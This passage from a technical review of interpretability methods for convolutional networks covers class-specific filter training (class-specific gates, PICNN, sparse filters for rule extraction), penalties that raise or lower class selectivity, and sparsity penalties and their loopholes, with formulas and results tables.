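Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested whether splitting improves predictions. Suppose a feature is used for both gulls and sparrows. When it responds to a gull, QPM raises the scores of the sparrows too. MonoQPM finds which of the feature's classes has the highest score, here a gull, and applies the feature's response only to classes that share that class's concept. This rule never changes the network's top prediction, so accuracy stays the same, but it lowers the scores of unlikely classes.

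The test measures this with conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of classes that contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate. Stray points for wrong classes make these sets larger. On ImageNet, at a guaranteed rate of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's. Fuzziness, a related measure for which lower is better, fell from 2.75 to 1.97 on birds and from 20.46 to 16.45 on ImageNet.

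A much simpler method did almost as well as MonoQPM. It clusters the classes by their weights in the original full network, without looking at the activations behind each feature. When it split each feature into two on average, its fuzziness was 2.00 on birds and 17.03 on ImageNet. MonoQPM was clearly better on a second version of the test, which penalizes mistakes about likely classes more heavily. On that version, the simple method worsened the ImageNet score from 9.73 to 10.2, while MonoQPM improved it to 9.33. The results support the claim that the features are mixed, but much of the benefit may come from grouping similar classes. Smaller sets also do not prove that each cluster has a single meaning.

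People cannot easily check the clusters either. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a feature that MonoQPM splits into one concept for white water birds and another for birds that resemble flycatchers. The images fit two explanations: the feature could respond to something different in each group, or to the eye of every bird. They conclude that visual inspection cannot settle such cases, because people do not know which concepts the network uses.

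## One class per filter

Some researchers want each filter to respond to only one class, so that a person can label it with the name of that class instead of searching for a part or concept that fits. Norrenbrock and colleagues had the opposite aim for QPM, whose features they designed to be shared by many classes.

In a convolutional network, each filter usually responds to several classes, and each class activates many filters. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call this filter-class entanglement in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, and consider it one of the main reasons these networks are hard to interpret. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PICNN* that a layer with $N$ filters has $2^N$ possible combinations of active filters, about a million for 20 filters, and each combination could stand for something different.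 If each class has its own group of filters, a person only has to know one group per class.

The interpretable CNN also assigns each filter to a class, but it is designed mainly to make each filter's response form a single compact peak. The methods of Liang and Guo are designed mainly to tie filters to classes, and they do not restrict which part of the object a filter responds to.

### The class-specific gate

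The class-specific gate of Liang and colleagues is a matrix $G$ with a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. The entry $G_{c,k}$, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly filter $k$ belongs to class $c$. In this example, three filters serve three classes:

| Class | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
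| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

During training, an image can take two paths. On the standard path, the classifier receives all the feature maps unchanged. On the gated path, the network multiplies each map by its filter's entry for the image's true class. If a photograph of a cat gives the filters average activations of 4, 2 and 3, the gated path passes on 4, 0 and 3, and the classifier has to recognise the cat without filter 2.

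The full loss is

$$L = CE(y,\hat y) + \lambda_1\, CE(y,\hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d\big(\lVert G\rVert_1,\, g\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction from the standard path and $\hat y^G$ the one from the gated path. $CE$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. The L1 norm $\lVert G\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the entries, and the function $d$ is zero until this sum exceeds a limit $g$.

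Without the limit, training could set every entry to 1, which would make the two paths identical. Each filter has to belong fully to at least one class, so the largest entry in each column is 1 and the sum is at least the number of filters. In the example, the entries add up to 3.7. With a limit of 3.5, the penalty would push training to weaken the links between filter 3 and the classes other than cat.

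Liang and colleagues train the two paths in different epochs because the gate blocks most filters, which makes the gradient through the gated path much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one epoch in three uses the gated path. After each gate update, the method divides every column by its largest entry and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The finished network uses only the standard path, so the gate, unlike the mask layer of the interpretable CNN, cannot make the feature maps look cleaner than the filters are.

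However, nothing in the formula directly penalizes a filter for responding to other classes. On a cat image, the gate blocks filter 2 completely, so that filter gets no gradient from the gated loss. Liang and colleagues argue that its response to cats shrinks anyway, because the same classifier has to produce similar outputs with and without the filter.

#### Results of the gate

With the gate, ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 91.69% to 91.92%, while ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.76% to 67.84%.

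Liang and colleagues tested whether the network depends on its class-specific filters by removing all the filters whose gate value for "plane" was above 0.5. The network could no longer recognise planes. The standard network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes.

In another experiment, they fixed the gates in advance. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 had six of ResNet-20's 64 filters to itself, and all classes shared the other four. On average, the weights of the filters that different classes activated most were about half as correlated as in the standard network, so the gates also made filters for different classes less alike.

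They also measured how well a single filter locates an animal in an image. For cats, the average overlap (IoU) between a filter's active region and the animal's outline rose from 0.38 to 0.47. The overlap for the map that combines all filters rose less, from 0.37 to 0.40.

### PICNN

PICNN replaces the graded gates with random on-or-off decisions. Its matrix $P$ contains probabilities. For an image of class $c$, the network switches filter $k$ on with probability $P_{c,k}$ and off otherwise, which statisticians call a Bernoulli draw. It then classifies the image twice with the same classifier. The first pathway uses all the feature maps, and the second uses only those of the filters that are on. The loss is

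$$L = CE(y,\hat y_1) + \lambda\, CE(y,\hat y_2)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 2.

A random draw has no useful gradient, because raising a probability from 0.70 to 0.71 usually leaves the outcome unchanged. Guo and colleagues therefore write the outcome $z_k$ as a sum:

$$z_k = P_{c,k} + \eta_k, \qquad \eta_k = \begin{cases} 1-P_{c,k} & \text{if } P_{c,k} \ge \epsilon_k \\ -P_{c,k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

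Here $\epsilon_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the probability is 0.7 and the random number is 0.4, then $\eta_k$ is 0.3 and $z_k$ is exactly 1. Training treats $\eta_k$ as a constant, so it calculates as if $z_k$ rose by the same amount as the probability. If a stronger signal from the filter would improve the second prediction, training makes the filter more likely to be on.

#### How the label leaks

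If the true label selects the row of $P$, the label can leak to the classifier. Suppose $P$ keeps filter 1 on only for cats and filter 2 on only for cars, and both filters output 5 for every image. The second pathway then receives (5, 0) for each cat and (0, 5) for each car. The classifier can predict the label from these values without any information from the image. When Guo and colleagues trained the network this way, the second loss quickly fell to zero.

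They solved this by drawing a class at random from the first pathway's predicted probabilities and using that class's row. If the first pathway gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for car, the second pathway uses the cat filters 60% of the time. If the filters output 5 for everything, the first pathway's prediction is no better than chance, so the choice of row no longer reveals the true class. As the first pathway improves, the drawn class matches the true one more often.

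The gated path in Liang and colleagues' method uses the true label in the same way, so it allows the same shortcut. The method's standard path must still classify images without the gate, which limits the damage. PICNN's solution is also imperfect, because the selection of filters still reveals the first pathway's prediction, which the second pathway could partly copy.

#### Three measures of class-specificity

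Guo and colleagues test the filters in two ways that involve removal. They measure accuracy with only the filters assigned to a class, which should stay high, and accuracy with all the other filters, which should fall. The third measure is the mutual information score of Liang and colleagues:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_k\; \max_c\; MI(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c})$$

where $a_k$ is the average activation of filter $k$ on an image, and $\mathbf{1}_{y=c}$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. For each filter, the score uses the class about which the activation carries the most information.

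In this example, there are four equally common classes, and each filter is either fully active or silent:

| Filter is active on | Information about "cat" |
|---|---|
| Cats | 0.56 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.22 |
| Every class | 0 |
| Every class except cats | 0.56 |

A filter for cats rightly scores much higher than a filter for both cats and dogs. But a filter that responds to everything except cats scores as high as the cat filter, because its lack of response indicates a cat just as reliably.

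The highest possible score also depends on the number of classes. It is about 0.33 with ten equally common classes, 0.056 with 100 and 0.031 with 200. Scores for different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

#### Results of PICNN

These are the results for ResNet-18, with the standard network first and PICNN second. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and STL-10 is another set of images in ten classes. Accuracies are in percent.

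| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy | Only the class's filters | Without them | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part (6) | 78.2 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 79.8 | 78.1 → 63.9 | 0.203 → 0.246 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 95.2 → 95.1 | 58.8 → 94.8 | 95.0 → 33.3 | 0.191 → 0.243 |
| STL-10 (10) | 89.5 → 89.6 | 77.8 → 89.3 | 89.4 → 65.7 | 0.148 → 0.224 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 75.5 → 72.4 | 3.9 → 70.7 | 75.3 → 13.1 | 0.020 → 0.026 |
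| TinyImageNet (200) | 61.9 → 55.5 | 1.0 → 51.4 | 61.9 → 8.2 | 0.010 → 0.017 |

PICNN barely reduces accuracy with up to ten classes, but reduces it by 3.1 points with 100 classes and 6.4 points with 200. Guo and colleagues do not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that similar classes need separate filters for the features they share, as in the interpretable CNN.

The very large improvements in the two removal tests are relative to a weak baseline. The standard network has no filter groups of its own, so Guo and colleagues gave it random groups. A random group has no particular connection to its class, so keeping only that group harms accuracy and removing it has little effect. A fairer baseline would assign each filter of the standard network to the class it responds to most strongly.

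Both tests also depend on group size. If every class's group contained all the filters, accuracy would be unchanged with the group and no better than chance without it. Both results would be ideal, even though no filter was specific to a class. PICNN's loss has no term that limits group size, whereas the class-specific gate has its L1 limit.

The mutual information score avoids both problems because it does not use the groups. PICNN's gains are smaller by this measure. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from about 59% to 75% of the maximum for ten equally common classes. On CIFAR-100, it rose from about 36% to 46%.

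Guo and colleagues also tried choosing the filters with Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates a discrete choice with a smooth function. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information score was almost the same, at 0.240 instead of 0.243, but accuracy without a class's filters was 91.0% instead of 33.3%. Filters that carry nearly the same amount of information about the classes can therefore produce very different results in the removal test. The difference may come mainly from how the two methods group the filters.

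Even with PICNN, a network can often recognize a class without the filters assigned to it. On the VOC Part animals, a MobileNetV2 with PICNN was 92.8% accurate with all its filters and 84.4% accurate without the class's filters. For EfficientNet-B0, the figures were 94.0% and 87.3%. In DenseNet-121, removing the class's filters with PICNN reduced accuracy less than removing a random group did in the standard network. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the many connections between DenseNet's layers bring too many low-level features into the last layer.

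The method also works on a vision transformer, where the score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.066 to 0.096 with slightly higher accuracy. It added at most 5% to the computing time.

#### Earlier methods in the same test

Guo and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with the class-specific gate and as a compositional CNN, which groups filters by the similarity of their feature maps.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 score | VOC Part accuracy | VOC Part score |
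|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.191 | 78.2 | 0.203 |
| Compositional CNN | 95.5 | 0.067 | 75.4 | 0.140 |
| Class-specific gate | 83.0 | 0.132 | 78.1 | 0.148 |
| PICNN | 95.1 | 0.243 | 80.0 | 0.246 |

The compositional CNN's mutual information score on CIFAR-10 was about a third of the standard network's. Guo and colleagues say that its training ignores classes, but the version that Shen and colleagues designed for several classes has a loss that encourages each group of filters to respond to only a few classes. Whatever the reason, a penalty meant to improve one kind of interpretability can make a network worse on a measure of another kind. A group of filters that responds to backgrounds or animal legs may be easy to name but carry little information about the class.

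The class-specific gate, like the interpretable CNN, did far worse when the developers of a rival method tested it. In its original paper, the gate raised the mutual information score on CIFAR-10 from 0.112 to 0.160 and slightly improved accuracy. In the test by Guo and colleagues, it lowered the score and reduced accuracy by 12 points. The results are not directly comparable, because the original paper used a smaller network, ResNet-20, trained from scratch, while Guo and colleagues generally started from ImageNet weights.

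### Filters that are either on or off

Class-specific filters can also supply the conditions in written rules. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an image shows a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but not a sink. The NeSyFOLD framework produces rules like this by converting each filter's output to true or false and passing the results to a rule-learning algorithm. The rules then replace the network's final layers.

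Rounding the outputs to true or false loses information. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, proposed a loss that prepares the filters for this step during training. It first assigns a small number of filters to each class, usually 5 or 20. For image $n$ and filter $k$, the target $t_{n,k}$ is 1 if the filter belongs to the image's class, and 0 otherwise. The loss then compresses the strength of the feature map $f_{n,k}$ to a number between 0 and 1:

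$$s_{n,k} = \sigma\big(\lVert f_{n,k}\rVert_2 - \theta_k\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The threshold $\theta_k$ is 0.6 times the filter's average strength plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. The loss compares the result with the target:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = -\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n,k}\Big[t_{n,k}\log s_{n,k} + (1-t_{n,k})\log(1-s_{n,k})\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $F$ the number of filters. If the threshold is 3 and the feature map has a strength of 5, then $s$ is 0.88. The filter contributes 0.13 to the sum if it belongs to the image's class and 2.13 if it does not. Unlike the class-specific gate, this loss directly penalizes a cat filter for responding to a car.

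Padalkar and colleagues compared an older method, Elite BackProp (Kasioumis et al., 2021), with five ways of using the loss. Elite BackProp strengthens the filters most likely to respond to a class and weakens the others. The figures are averages over six sets of scene photographs and one of traffic signs. A rule set's size is the number of conditions in it.

| Training | Accuracy of the rules (%) | Size of the rule set | Accuracy of the network (%) |
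|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78 | 36 | 90 |
| New loss added halfway, filters chosen by activation | 77 | 30 | 90 |
| New loss from the start, filters chosen by activation | 86 | 24 | 89 |
| New loss from the start, filters chosen at random | 87 | 17 | 90 |
| As above, without the classification loss | 79 | 14 | 26 |
| Random filters, without thresholds | 61 | 12 | 81 |

The best version made the rules 9 points more accurate than Elite BackProp did and halved the number of conditions. On average, the rules were 3 points less accurate than the network, but the gap was larger on harder tasks. With five types of room, the rules reached 75% accuracy and the network 85%. Thresholds matter because the strength of a feature map is never negative. Without one, $s$ cannot fall below 0.5, so no filter can reach a target of 0.

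Choosing filters at random worked better than choosing those that already responded most to the class. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that one cannot tell from ordinary training which filters suit the new loss. The result also shows that a filter's earlier specialisation matters little, since training can turn an arbitrary filter into a detector for an assigned class.

Padalkar and colleagues also trained a version without the classification loss, and they conclude from it that the sparsity loss alone can guide filters to meaningful concepts. The filter that mattered most for bathrooms responded to toilets and sinks, and the one for bedrooms responded to beds. But the sparsity loss uses the class labels, because they determine every target. Each class has its own pattern of active filters, and the loss trains the network to produce the right pattern. This is still classification, so it is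 not surprising that rules can recover the classes. The evidence for concepts is also thin, since it covers one filter per class and only the three images that activated that filter most strongly.

Elite BackProp remains in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* recommended it in 2026 for keeping rule sets small, and says it often shrinks them by more than 60% without reducing accuracy. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* extended the general approach to transformers in 2025, and reports 5.14% better accuracy than a standard transformer.

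### Raising and lowering selectivity

All these methods assume that class-selective filters are worth having. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured how selective each unit is with an index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. These are some examples for a dataset with 200 classes:

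| Unit | Favourite class | Other classes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response to every class | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate preference | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Responds to one class | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Responds equally to ten classes | 3 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

As the last row shows, a unit can respond equally to ten unrelated classes and still have an index close to 1, because the other 190 classes lower the average. The index can also be high for a unit that almost never responds. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds only to ten cat images. Its index is 1, although it misses most cats.

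The advantage of the index is that it has a gradient, so it can be part of the loss:

$$L = CE(y,\hat y) - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average index, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The output layer is excluded because it has to be selective. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it, so a single number can turn selectivity up or down. This avoids a weakness of experiments that remove units from a finished network. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect, even if the job is essential.

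#### Effects on accuracy

Lowering selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% when the average index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. It dropped below that of the standard network only when the index fell to about 0.10. The conference version, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2021), also reports a gain of about 1% for ResNet50. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. VGG16 lost about 1% when selectivity fell by a factor of ten.

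Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network Leavitt and Morcos tried, even at the weakest setting. With the penalty's strength set to 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, the penalty also left some units permanently inactive, which could have explained the lost accuracy. To check, they repeated the experiment with a version of ReLU that keeps units active, and accuracy still collapsed.

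They also tested whether selectivity in the low-selectivity networks had only moved from single units into mixtures of units, as happens when a layer is rotated. For each layer, they searched for the rotation that made the units as selective as possible. The more strongly the penalty had discouraged selectivity, the less of it this search recovered, so most of the reduction was real. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered about the same amount of selectivity whatever the penalty's strength.

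This exception matters because the gate and PICNN act on the last convolutional layer. Leavitt and Morcos also tested their penalty on the last three layers alone. Lowering selectivity there improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and reduced ResNet20's, so selectivity is evidently more useful near the output. But raising selectivity in those layers also reduced accuracy immediately in both networks.

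The gate and PICNN still achieved good accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they constrain filters less strictly than the index does. The index rewards every unit for responding to a single class, while the gate can let similar classes share filters and PICNN allows overlapping groups. The two methods also change only one layer. Both lost accuracy on datasets with many classes, where it is harder to keep filters separate.

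#### When in training selectivity matters

It is puzzling that networks develop selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the selectivity index in ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet. The index rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high, at about 0.7, in the last group of layers.

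They then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, at a strength Leavitt and Morcos had found very damaging. If the penalty was present from the start, the network never reached normal accuracy while the penalty remained on. If it began after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as with no penalty. Selectivity in these layers therefore seems to matter mainly during the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers first learn crude shortcuts to the classes, which later layers pass on, and that the selective units in a finished network are left over from this phase. They do not know why the phase is necessary. Encouraging extra selectivity during this phase also made the network worse.

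Selective units in the last group of layers remained important throughout training. Removing the most selective units there did more damage than removing random ones, whereas in the early and middle layers it did less. The claim that networks do not need class selectivity is therefore well supported for most of the network but not for its last layers.

#### Effects on robustness

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same penalty to study how altering images affects networks' accuracy. They first tested kinds of damage that can occur naturally. Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on damaged TinyImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%, and it helped with all 15 types of damage. It also helped with 14 of 15 types for ResNet50, and with 14 of 19 types for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Raising selectivity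 had no effect or reduced accuracy.

By contrast, more selective networks were more robust to adversarial changes, which an attacker calculates specifically to fool the network. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units in less selective networks take part more consistently in processing every image, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

The class-specific gate also made a network harder to fool when Liang and colleagues tested it with two attacks that use only the network's predictions. Changing a single pixel fooled the standard network in 14% of cases and the gated one in 2%. For the other attack, the rates were 15% and 2%. Selective filters could therefore be preferable for security, but networks that have them may perform worse on blurred or noisy photographs.

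### What a cat filter explains

These experiments test accuracy and robustness, but not whether people understand the network. A property can help people understand a network even if the task doesn't require it, as the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues showed for nameable filters. If selective filters made explanations much clearer, a small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting.

Leavitt and Morcos's second objection is that a selective unit can look important to a reader when the network hardly depends on it. They cite a 2018 study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, in which removing a class-selective unit reduced accuracy for certain classes, but not always for the one the unit preferred. The label "cat filter" would be misleading for a unit whose removal did not reduce accuracy on cats, however strongly the unit responded to them.

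Training for class-specific filters can reduce this risk by making the network depend on those filters. The gated network could not recognise planes without its plane filters. But this dependence has to be checked for each network, since PICNN's MobileNetV2 still recognised most animals without the filters assigned to them.

A more basic objection is that a cat filter only repeats the output label. The network already provides a score for "cat", and learning that the cat filters were active does little to explain why that score is high. The traffic-sign experiment of Padalkar and colleagues comes close to this extreme, since the rules for 43 kinds of sign contained 43 conditions on average, or one per kind. Rules of the form "it is a stop sign if the stop-sign filter is on" would be short and accurate but would not explain the classification. The size of a rule set is therefore a poor measure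 of interpretability when the loss has trained the filters to represent the classes.

Zhang and colleagues' example of a filter that responds to a cat's head and legs has the same problem. If the filter responds to nothing else, it is perfectly class-specific, with a high selectivity index and mutual information score, but it is just as ambiguous.

Class-specific filters can be informative if a person examines what they respond to. A bathroom filter that responds to toilets and sinks shows which objects the network relies on, and a cat filter that responded to sofas would reveal a mistake. Several filters for one class might also respond to different parts or varieties of it. But the gate, PICNN and the sparsity loss do not reward such differences, and a person would still need a method like Network Dissection to find them. Guo and colleagues count it as an advantage that PICNN's filters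 reveal their concepts without any such method, but without one the filters reveal only the class name.

Filters shared between classes can be more informative than filters that each serve one class. Liang and colleagues let similar classes share filters partly because this reveals which classes the network treats as alike. When their network misclassified CIFAR-10 images, it tended to confuse classes with many features in common, such as cars and trucks. A shared filter for wheels would help explain that confusion, and one for the cargo area could show what separates the two classes. If cars and trucks had completely separate filters, a person would see only that the wrong group was active.

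## Sparse responses

A sparsity penalty increases the training loss when filters respond, on the theory that a filter that is inactive most of the time will have a single meaning. It needs no labels and does not specify a part or class for a filter to represent. By contrast, the sparse final layers of Norrenbrock and colleagues limit the links between features and classes, and the loss of Padalkar and colleagues uses class labels to determine which filters should respond.

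### Three kinds of sparsity

Researchers call a layer sparse if few filters respond to each image, if each filter responds to few images, or if each feature map is active in few places. Having few active filters per image keeps the explanation of a prediction short. A filter that responds to few images has fewer possible meanings, and a map with few active locations shows where the pattern is.

A layer can be sparse in one of these ways and not in another. This table gives the pooled responses of four filters in each of three layers:

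| Image | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Car | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| Bus | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |

In layer A, only one filter responds to each image, but it is always the same one, so knowing which filter responded doesn't help identify the image. In layer B, each filter responds to only one of the four images, but that image is the cat for every filter. In layer C, each image activates only one filter, and each filter responds to only one image. In all three layers, 12 of the 16 responses are zero, so the overall share of zeros, which many papers report as "sparsity", doesn't distinguish them.

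The table also omits where in the map each filter is active. If the network pools by summing, a response of 4 could come from one activation of 4 or sixteen of 0.25. A filter for cat fur could respond to very few images and still be active over half the map in each of them.

### L1, L1/L2 and top-k

The usual sparsity penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, write it as a sum over images and units. In a convolutional layer, the sum also runs over locations:

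$$P_1 = \sum_{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} \left|x^{n}_{k,ij}\right|$$

where $n$ is the image, $k$ the filter and $(i,j)$ the location. As in the earlier cat example, the gradient of this penalty is 1 for every activation above zero, however small.

This constant push produces exact zeros. Suppose the task loss is lowest when an activation $x$ equals $a$, and grows as $\frac{1}{2}(x-a)^2$. Adding the penalty $\lambda x$ moves the best value to $\max(a-\lambda,\,0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an activation of 3 falls to 2.5 and one of 0.2 falls to zero. A squared penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}x^2$, would divide both by 1.5, giving 2 and 0.13, so the weak response would stay above zero.

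L1 measures the total amount of activity but not how it is distributed. Layers A, B and C all have an L1 norm of 16. Dividing by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gives a measure of concentration that does not depend on scale:

$$R(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_k |x_k|}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

| Responses | L1 | L2 | L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
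| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ratio ranges from 1, when a single response is active, to $\sqrt{n}$, when $n$ responses are equal. For an activation above zero, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\left(1 - x_k\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

so training strengthens activations above $\lVert x\rVert_2^2/\lVert x\rVert_1$ and weakens the rest. For the responses (3, 1), this threshold is 10/4 = 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks. If all responses are exactly equal, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect until something else makes them differ. If all of them are zero, the ratio is undefined.

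*Learning Sparse Filters in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with a l1/l2 Pseudo-Norm* (2020) applies the same ratio to the filter weights of VGG11. A stronger penalty set more filters to zero and lowered accuracy. Zeroing filters makes the network smaller, but it doesn't make the remaining filters respond less often.

A third option is top-k selection, a structural change rather than a penalty, which keeps the $k$ largest responses and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, the responses (3, 0.5, 2, 0.1) become (3, 0, 2, 0). Unlike L1, this does not shrink the responses it keeps. Selecting separately for each image fixes the number of active filters per image but not how often each filter is active. Layer A therefore satisfies the constraint with $k = 1$. A filter that is never selected gets no gradient and cannot improve.

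*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) combines top-k with L1 or L1/L2 penalties in sparse autoencoders, and penalizes only units that are active somewhere in the current batch. Without that restriction, the number of dead units, which never respond, rose in nearly every configuration, typically tenfold or more.

### The rescaling loophole

A network can lower the L1 penalty without making a layer sparser by halving a filter's activations and doubling the next layer's weights for that filter, which leaves the network's output unchanged. This works because ReLU only cuts off negative values, so $\operatorname{ReLU}(cz) = c\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$.

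Choi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They multiplied each unit in one layer by a random number between 0 and 1 and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The average size of the positive activations fell from 6.79 to 3.37, but the error rate stayed at 2.54% and the share of activations equal to zero stayed at 36%.

Without a limit on the weights, training could repeat this indefinitely and bring the L1 penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Weight decay provides a limit. Suppose the L1 penalty for a filter is 15, and weight decay adds 1 for the incoming weights and 1 for the outgoing ones, for a total of 17. Scaling the filter by $c$ changes the total to $15c + c^2 + 1/c^2$. This is lowest at $c = 0.5$, where it is 11.75, so training would halve the activations and stop there. At $c = 0.25$ the total is back up to 19.8, because the outgoing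 weights have become so large.

The L1/L2 ratio prevents a network from lowering the penalty by rescaling filters only if it is computed over each filter's responses to different images. Scaling a filter then has no effect on the ratio, and the penalty rewards each filter for responding to few images. Choi and colleagues prove that, apart from reordering the units, multiplying each unit by its own positive number is the only linear change to a ReLU layer that the next layer can always undo. Such scaling can still lower the ratio if it is computed across different filters on one image. For example, the responses (3, 3) have a ratio of 1.41, and shrinking the second filter's response to a tenth gives (3, 0.3), with a ratio of 1.09.

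### From rare responses to one meaning

Sparsity plausibly helps to separate meanings. Suppose one filter responds to heads and another to wheels. A decorrelation penalty cannot distinguish this pair from the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, but an L1 penalty can. An image with only a head gives responses of (2, 0) before the rotation and (1.41, −1.41) after it. The absolute values add up to 2 and 2.83, so the L1 penalty is lower for the separate filters. The same holds for an image with only a wheel.

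When both are present, the rotated filters have the lower L1 penalty instead. They give (2.83, 0), which sums to 2.83, while the separate filters give (2, 2), which sums to 4. L1 therefore separates things that usually appear apart, but it can merge them if they appear together often enough. In this example, it favours the mixture if images with both are more than about 0.7 times as common as images with just one. ReLU lowers the mixture's penalty further by turning the −1.41 into zero. But this loses information, because a head with a strength of 4 would then produce the same responses as a head and a wheel with a strength of 2 each.

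The larger gap in the argument is that sparsity penalties don't discourage a filter from responding to two things that never appear together. In a collection of 100,000 images, a filter that responds to 1,000 cats is active on 1% of them, and so is a filter that responds to 500 cats and 500 cars. If cats and cars have separate filters, the responses are (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, and if they share one, the responses are (1, 0) for both. In both cases, the L1 norm and the L1/L2 ratio across filters are 1 for every image, and the layer satisfies top-1 selection. Only the task loss can keep cats and cars in separate filters, and doing so reduces it little if other filters already distinguish them.

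Polysemantic filters, which respond to unrelated things, are common in practice. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two units that Dreyer and colleagues found in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50 in 2024. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Extreme sparsity does not rule out such units. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found them in sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 units, of which only around 100 were active at a time.

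Sparsity can also split one meaning among several filters. *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (2019), which trained an autoencoder on small patches of ImageNet photographs, points out that L1 arbitrarily keeps one of several highly correlated filters. Such correlation is common with images because neighbouring pixels are so alike. If a layer has two nearly identical filters for heads and one doesn't respond, that doesn't mean there is no head.

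An L1 penalty can even create polysemantic units. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows this in a small model that has enough units to give each feature its own. L1 concentrates each feature in a single unit, usually the one that fit it best at the start of training. With $m$ units, the chance that two given features have the same best unit is $1/m$. In about half of these cases, the unit can keep both features, one as positive values and the other as negative values. For $n$ features, this gives roughly $n^2/4m$ shared units. With 256 features, that is about 64 shared units in a model with 256 units and about 4 in a model with 4,096. A filter followed by ReLU cannot output negative values, so these numbers do not carry over directly to convolutional networks.

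### What toy models show

In real networks, nobody has a complete list of the features that the units should represent. Toy models avoid this problem by using artificial data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network compresses $n$ features into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstructs them:

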